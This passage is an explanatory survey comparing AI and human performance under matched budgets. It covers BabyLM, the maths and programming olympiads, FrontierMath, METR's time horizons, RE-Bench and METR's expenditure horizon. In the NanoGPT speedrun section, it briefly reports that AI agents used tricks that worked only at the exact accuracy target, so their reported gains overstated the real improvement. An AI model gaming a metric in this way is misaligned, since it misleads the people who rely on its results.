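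Byrnes also objects to leaving repetition and simulation out of the comparison. A person who replays a memory or a chess position pays little attention to anything new, so mental practice takes up waking hours that could have gone to new experience. A machine can add millions of simulated games to its real ones. Extra passes over the data help an engineer who is short of text, but Byrnes doesn't think they make the machine's learning more like a person's.

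### Training on a child's amount of text

The BabyLM competition tests the question directly by limiting the amount of training text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025 they have also been limited to ten passes over the text. The models start from scratch, so the competition matches them with people on the number of words, but not on what people gain from evolution and the senses.

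The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are" and "the cats is". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The human baseline comes from 20 paid people who judged 335 pairs each.

| Who | Text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| People, individually | | about 90% |
| People, by majority | | 96% |
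| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| Best English entry by May 2026 | 100 million words | 81% |
| Ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million words | 67–73% |

The human and GPT-BERT scores come from Bazin and colleagues, the May figure from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), and the September range from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The last two rows belong to the fourth and latest round, which ended with a workshop in Budapest in October 2026. GPT-BERT had no limit on its passes over the text, and the 2026 entrants were competing on an average of nine tests, including BLiMP, so the lower scores in the latest round don't mean that the field has gone backwards.

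So a model trained on as much text as a child encounters gets most of the way to a person's score on basic grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on thousands of times as much text. The gap in sample efficiency between people and models is therefore far smaller for common grammar than the difference in total text would imply.

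The gap is larger for other abilities. All the models in the third round did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on each task. Yang and colleagues report that models in the 2026 category for 10 million words scored 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5. Models also do poorly on rare grammar. One trained on 10 million words scored 65% on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, and did barely better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues found that training on five to ten times as much text hardly improved the weakest areas.

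They also found signs that the models learn differently from children. A model trained on transcripts of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. Ordering the text by difficulty didn't reliably help. Ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the earlier rounds defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and keep learning from it, but Bazin and colleagues consider that assumption unjustified.

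The competition also weakens the argument from in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing the extra training on each language-understanding task with a plain question in the prompt, but concluded that the models had read too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite research finding that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times a person's lifetime total. Frontier models do learn quickly in context, but with current methods they must first read more text than any person could.

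### When inefficient training is worth it

Patel doesn't think that poor sample efficiency makes AI uneconomic. A person could never read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer, and can work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model on all that code once, in parallel, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The same reasoning applies to training a small model on far more text than the best split of computing power between model size and text would suggest, since the developer pays more once to make every later use cheaper.

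Amortisation, which spreads the cost of training over many uses, supports the claim that AI does a common task at lower cost, provided that running the model is also cheap enough. The claim that a finished system performs better doesn't need amortisation, because it doesn't depend on how much text the system was trained on. Neither amortisation nor better performance supports the claim that AI learns better than people.

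The saving also depends on having many similar tasks. If only one firm uses a procedure, the cost of hundreds of expert examples is spread over few sessions, and an employee who can learn it in a week may well be cheaper. Patel expects companies to train models to do common office work, but notes that some jobs, including software engineering, involve new problems every day. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

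## Contests and open problems in mathematics and programming

Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so neither a student nor a model can have practised on the exact questions, though both prepare on old ones. The rules also fix the time and usually the tools, which helps make comparisons between people and AI fair. But organisers wrote the rules for people and had no reason to limit how many copies of a contestant could work at once.

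### What a time limit controls

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day to write full proofs for three of them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six and scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, this took two to three days of computation. Three days is 16 times the length of a student's daily session. DeepMind's staff had also translated the problems into a formal language by hand.

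In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their systems had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) within the students' time limit, exactly enough for gold. Scientific American reported that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. That year's problems were poor at separating a good system from a very good one. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had one exceptionally hard problem and five much easier ones. Both systems solved the five easier problems and failed on the hard one.

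The 4.5-hour limit ruled out the three-day searches of 2024, but it controls only wall-clock time. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model for one session gets 4,500 hours of work from them.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect scores by AI under official grading. Only 7 of that year's 666 students did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished and set a deadline for answers. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned any human help during the test. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the questions to four other leading models, which all scored 42.

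By 2026, a gold-medal score no longer took much computing. Cline, a company that makes coding tools, ran eight models on that year's IMO problems for *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), using graders who didn't know which model had written each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about $17, or 140 times as much. A single run that close to the cutoff is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model would reliably reach gold. Still, the nine hours contestants get would cost about $65 at the US minimum wage, so AI now does better on these problems for the same money, if the cost of training is left out.

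### Tao's warning

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a boy, responded to the 2025 announcements by describing how a human team could get better results while still writing its own answers. Tao wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources it gets and how people report its results. He imagined a team leader who changes the exam in seven ways. Under some of these formats, students who might not always reach bronze could reliably win gold. The table compares his list with what the two companies disclosed.

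| Change to the exam | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time | Two 4.5-hour sessions; amount of computing undisclosed | 4.5-hour limit; extra "thinking time"; amount of computing undisclosed |
| Rewritten questions | Official wording | Official wording |
| Calculators, textbooks or internet | No tools or internet | No tools, but a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems |
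| Students work together | Undisclosed | The model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them |
| Hints from the leader | Undisclosed, though OpenAI said the model was not specific to the IMO | General hints on IMO problems in the instructions |
| The leader submits only the best answer | Undisclosed | The model compared possible solutions before giving one |
| The team withdraws silently if it fails | Possible, because OpenAI ran its own test | Harder, because IMO officials graded the answers |

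Both companies therefore had good answers to the concerns about rewriting the problems and about the time limit. Google's method included versions of the teamwork and hints that Tao described, and OpenAI said too little to show whether its method used either. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

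Other results from 2025 suggest that such differences matter a great deal. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions under one procedure, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same IMO. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that an outside group solved five of the six problems with one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding many steps around it.

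The same article argues that Tao's objections are valid but change little, because nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of those advantages, and a machine that can think in parallel at the IMO can also do so at work. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that the finished systems could solve olympiad problems, but it doesn't help rank them against gold medallists, which was Tao's concern. The 12-cent run of 2026 is better evidence on that point, because 12 cents can't pay for thousands of hidden copies.

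### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The effect of extra attempts is easier to isolate in programming, where a judge runs each program and reports a score. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 60, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

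The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 5%, but sixty attempts per problem won't raise that rate. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. If a tester picks one of the sixty answers at random, the chance that it is correct is still 5%.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), students have ten hours for six programming problems. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and a contestant keeps the best score from up to 50 submissions. OpenAI entered a specialised model, o1-ioi, in 2024 and described the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The system worked in four steps:

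1. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote 256 random test inputs and grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. It ranked the groups with a trained scoring function and marked down programs that failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

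| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, submissions picked by the system | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, a later model | 50 | 396 |
| Gold line | 50 | about 360 |

With the limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile of contestants, but it would have won gold with 10,000. The same model wrote the programs in both cases, but with 10,000 submissions the official judge picked out the good ones. Choosing submissions well added 57 points to the score, and leaving the choice to the judge added another 149.

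OpenAI's o3 scored above the gold medal threshold with 50 submissions and much less help from engineers. It wrote 1,024 candidate programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. In training, o3 had learned to check its fast program against a slower, simpler one that it also wrote, so it could find many of its own mistakes. OpenAI ran the test after the contest and checked that the problems were not in the training data. More training compute had replaced some of the attempts, but o3 still wrote far more programs per problem than a student would.

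Systems with openly available models use similar methods. The system in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) also groups programs by behaviour, then uses the length of the model's reasoning as a rough guide to which are correct. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-level score of 439 points on the 2025 IOI problems with up to 2,000 generated programs, and 508 points with up to 5,000. These attempts weren't independent, because the model saw the judge's verdicts on its earlier submissions. A student who learns from a rejected program benefits in the same way, so the formula could underestimate the value of another try here.

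### Contests under shared rules

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system had the same time limit and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). It solved all 12 problems, which no human team did. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini system solved 10, which would have put it in second place.

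The shared rules covered the problems, the time limit and the judging, but neither company disclosed how much hardware it used. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that the company's models could run code but had no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one on its ninth submission.

The Japanese site AtCoder holds annual finals that include a heuristic division, where contestants write programs for one open-ended problem with no perfect answer and are ranked by the quality of their solutions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave contestants ten hours and required them to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 submissions. The rules did not limit how many versions contestants could test before submitting one, so more hardware allowed more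 testing. OpenAI's model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won.

The result was very different in 2026. The organisers chose a heuristic problem they hoped would suit people, but OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, which gives a rough idea of how much extra time would have made the contest even. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) closed submissions from ten at night until eight in the morning. The break lets people sleep, which a program doesn't need to do.

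In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best person scored 4,300. The system needed several attempts and about three hours for one of the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Each wrong attempt adds five minutes to a contestant's time, but under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), time only breaks ties in points. The penalties therefore couldn't have changed the system's lead.

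Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that the system had no internet access and was a model with a small harness for using more computing during the contest. AtCoder's contest pages set no limit on that computing. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI beats the best competitive programmers in the same number of hours, but they don't show who would win with equal hardware or money.

An agent from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, beat 804 people in an AtCoder heuristic contest, at a published computing cost of about $1,300. That would pay one person for about 11 hours, slightly longer than the 2025 AtCoder finals, at the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* uses as the salary rate for AI researchers.

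Some organisers now run separate contests for models. In the 2026 models track of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, each entrant had two six-hour windows to solve three problems each, and each window opened when the students began the same round. IOAI (2026) scored every entry in one fixed environment, so no organisation could gain an advantage from the machines that ran its solutions. But each organisation ran its model on its own machines, so it could still gain an advantage by using more computing power to find those solutions.

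### FrontierMath's human teams

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In 2025, Epoch AI, which runs it, brought about forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to obtain a human baseline. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions, using computers and the internet but no AI. They competed against OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then among the best models on the test.

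| How to count | People | AI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | AI, by less than one question |
| Best team | 26% | 22% | People |
| Questions that any team solved | 35% | 22% | People |
| Average team, adjusted for difficulty | 30% | 37% | AI |
| Any team, adjusted for difficulty | 52% | 37% | People |

The last two rows adjust for the competition having a larger share of the hardest questions than the full benchmark. Epoch AI settled on 30–50% as the most informative baseline but doubted the adjustment, which gives the model 37% when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The human figures may be too high for the same reason.

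The choice between the average and the pooled score depends partly on expertise. The advanced questions covered four fields, and no team had specialists in all of them, so the average underestimates what a well-chosen team could do. Pooling the answers makes up for the missing expertise, but it gives people up to eight tries at a question while the model gets one.

If every team had had an independent 19% chance on every question, the formula for repeated attempts implies that at least one of the eight would have solved about 81% of them. The real figure was 35%, so the teams mostly solved the same questions. Most of the questions that no team solved were probably too hard for any of them in the time available.

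Time can also be measured in two ways, by the clock or by total human work. The teams had about 12 minutes on the clock per question, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes. But each team had four or five people working at once, so it could spend nearly an hour of human work on each question. Epoch AI thought that people would have done substantially better with more time, and in a survey afterwards participants said they had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

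Newer models have passed all of these baselines. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three difficulty tiers that the competition drew from, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). It also scored 88% on a harder fourth tier, where Anthropic's best model had been below 10% at the start of the year. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These models clearly lead the 2025 teams, but those teams had only one afternoon, and no comparable group has had a month to work on the problems.

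Extra resources also help models with research problems. In a June 2026 test, a system called IMProofBench let a ChatGPT model query models from other companies when it got stuck. The system had the best result, six or seven out of ten, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In some cases the queries cost almost $1,000.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

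OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

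According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, OpenAI could benefit from a huge number of attempts even though nobody knew the answer in advance.

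If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run, after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations in around 50 hours. The Euler work took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or 2.5 working years. If the Euler agents started with the first wave, the larger group had about 38 hours left, or 380,000 agent-hours.

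An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Even if they worked the maximum of 880,000 agent-hours, that is almost 150,000 tokens per agent-hour, or about 110,000 words, more than twenty times what a fast typist can produce. But much of a mathematician's thinking is never written down, and agents may write thousands of lines that lead nowhere.

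The agents were also copies of the same model, so they shared most of their knowledge and blind spots. Ten thousand mathematicians would differ much more. But the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, and mathematicians couldn't read one another's work fast enough to finish in four days. One mathematician couldn't work for 440 years either, though a person who spent even ten years on the problem would learn from it in a way that an agent can't in 88 hours.

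People at OpenAI also contributed by assigning some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They showed agents the Euler solution, switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Several of these kinds of help are on Tao's list, but an open problem has no exam rules, and the help doesn't make the proof less correct. It does mean that the 440 years leave out some human work.

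The agents' prior knowledge is also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the argument over whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

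Comparing by cost gives a much smaller human equivalent than comparing by hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, including those for other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, which at $119 an hour would pay for about 27 working years instead of 440. This estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. Nobody has given a team of mathematicians the same sum to spend on such a problem, though researchers have compared people and AI on equal budgets in smaller research tasks.

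## Software and AI research tasks under equal budgets

Many people and many models can attempt the same small programming or research task, so testers can compare them at several budgets. METR, a research non-profit, uses such tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the working time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should complete about half of the tasks that take such a person ten hours.

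### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add details about the human data:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each of the 228 tasks.
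2. METR combines the times of the people who succeeded, using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks it had too few successes or no valid measurement, and used an expert's value instead.
3. Each model attempts each task six times without human help, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

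The curve has this form:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The number *α* rises with the model's ability, and *β* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and *β* is 0.7. Its predicted success rate is then 91% on one-hour tasks, 20% on forty-hour tasks and 80% on tasks of about two and a half hours, so its 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

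A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every ten-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

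The people who set the times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code might finish the same work much faster, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't match ten hours of that person's work. METR also chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that models do worse on messier ones.

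The difference may be very large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from another index of model ability, so METR never measured them. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Even if these problems explain much of the gap, it's too large to treat a METR horizon as a forecast of what a model can do in an ordinary job.

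### How firm the estimates are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth later sped up. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the choice of tasks alone can change the estimated trend.

By then, few tasks were still hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

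Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff reportedly considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

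Nine days later, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. Suppose three people finish a task in two hours each and a fourth gives up after six. METR would record two hours, but an employer who paid all four would get three finished tasks for twelve hours of work, or four hours each. Counting failed attempts increases the human time assigned to tasks, which raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

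Differences between people matter more. If all of METR's times were too high or too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) also found in March that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The table applies these changes to a model with a ten-hour horizon.

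| Change to the analysis | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | 12.8 to 14.7 hours |
| Human times too high by the typical difference between people | 4.3 hours |
| Human times too low by the same factor | 23 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | as low as 6.5 hours |

The doubling time changes by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts all the models' horizons by the same proportion and doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate could be wrong, though, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the latest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

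Equal steps on METR's chart also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian used models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is for AI. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well.

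### RE-Bench at two, eight and thirty-two hours

METR's horizons don't hold budgets equal, because METR lets each model work until more computing hardly improves its results. An earlier METR test, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), did match working time. It gave people and AI agents seven research problems in machine learning. Each problem came with a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) and a way to score new versions. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a small piece of low-level code.

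Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts, and in 24% they matched or beat a strong solution prepared in advance. The AI agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-preview.

| Total time per problem | Ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | Experts, with twice the best agent's score |

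The human result in the 32-hour row is the best from four different experts who each worked for eight hours, and an agent's 32 hours were also split into separate runs. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of repeated attempts more than that of working longer. An expert who continued for four days would have learned from the first day's mistakes, so the experts' lead might have been even larger.

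The two-hour row may be somewhat unfair to people, because their results come from eight-hour attempts. Someone who expects eight hours can reasonably spend the first two reading the code, while an agent that tests a new solution every few minutes will have a result much sooner.

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and on the kernel problem both models beat all nine experts who tried it. The problems suited this approach because the agents could score each version and keep the best. Agents also cost much less than experts, so people would have taken the lead later if the comparison had matched money instead of time.

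The experts' RE-Bench results still date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. METR now includes RE-Bench in the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored so highly on it that leaving out all the public tasks would cut the model's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. Most other models' horizons would hardly change. The high scores could come from practice on RE-Bench, which had been public for more than a year, or from a real improvement at this kind of work.

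### What an hour of work costs

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a METR chart to calculate what models cost per hour of human work they replace. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks within its horizon. METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's models, and Ord suspects the estimates were too high.

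These prices don't allow for failure. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR describes a correction by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. At $120 an hour, GPT-5's attempt at a two-hour task costs $240. With a success rate of 50%, each success costs $480, twice the engineer's $240. On 45-minute tasks, GPT-5 is far cheaper, at about $10 per attempt compared with the engineer's $90.

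Even the corrected figure depends on the assumption that a failed task is worth retrying. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model that fails once will therefore often keep failing, and someone will then have to pay a person to do the task.

### The expenditure horizon

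In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that puts money on both sides of the comparison. It starts with two curves, one showing how a person's score rises with total spending and the other showing the same for an agent. Spending includes wages, model fees and the computing used for experiments. Agents usually lead at low budgets and people at high ones. The budget at which the curves cross is the agent's expenditure horizon. More exactly, it is the largest budget *x* for which

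agent's score at *x* ≥ human score at *x*

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the record from about 45 minutes to under 2 in 82 steps. Further progress is therefore hard, and it is a better guide to real research than progress on a problem nobody has worked on.

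To find the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

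The estimate is rough and probably too low, since it leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the records. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year beyond the time counted. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average in the interviews.

Six agents started from the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s at once, while human contributors mostly experimented on one. METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky timings and found no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four agents had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Each of these two gains is the size of one or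 two typical human contributions.

At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% with $10,000, almost three times as much as Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 found a better way to load data, which the competition's maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. But both agents also used tricks that worked only at the exact accuracy target, and the maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

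METR recalculated the horizons with other assumptions about human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, but the gain at which the human and agent curves cross changes much less. Opus 4.8's gain at the crossing is about 1.3% if human work costs $2,500 per 1%, and 1.4% if it costs $10,000 per 1%. The agent's curve is almost flat by then, so a higher human cost moves the crossing far to the right but barely upwards.

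The agent and human costs also cover different things. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of most agents' costs, but the human figure leaves out computing because contributors spent little on it. METR thinks a less wasteful harness would make the agents cheaper without improving the best result they can reach. The March record already included some improvements made by AI, so there were probably fewer easy ones left for the agents to find.

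### Why more spending helps agents less

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that even if an agent can beat a person with $1,000, running it ten times won't give ten times the gain, because an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. There are few tasks that an agent could do, but only at a higher price than a person. With more spending, an agent therefore quickly finishes everything it can do and then makes little progress.

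Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples. Suppose an agent picks very fast but can reach only the low branches. It fills its basket when a taller person has barely started, then runs out of apples it can reach, while the person keeps picking. A second agent of the same height wouldn't help. The comparison also explains why METR wanted a problem that other agents had not already worked on. Earlier agents take exactly the apples that the next agent could have reached, whereas earlier human work takes them from all over the tree.

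The explanation fits both RE-Bench and NanoGPT, in which agents led at first and then fell behind. It also agrees with work by McFadyen and colleagues, cited in METR's review, which found that newer models improve mainly by completing more kinds of task and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. However, the explanation applies only to today's agents. A new model could make gains that they can't, and the argument doesn't imply a limit on how far it could go.

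One consequence is that equal budgets are not what a sensible employer would choose. Someone who wants the most value for money keeps spending on agents until another dollar brings in only a dollar of value. Cunningham shows that at this point

spending ÷ value = elasticity

where the elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, a dollar spent on agents produces $10 of value on average and a dollar spent on people produces $2. Agents could then do much of the useful work while accounting for a small share of the budget, and the employer would still hire people for the rest.

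The expenditure horizon stops working once an agent is ahead of humans at every budget, because the human and agent curves never cross. METR's review suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the agent's cost, which still gives a meaningful ratio in that case.

### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

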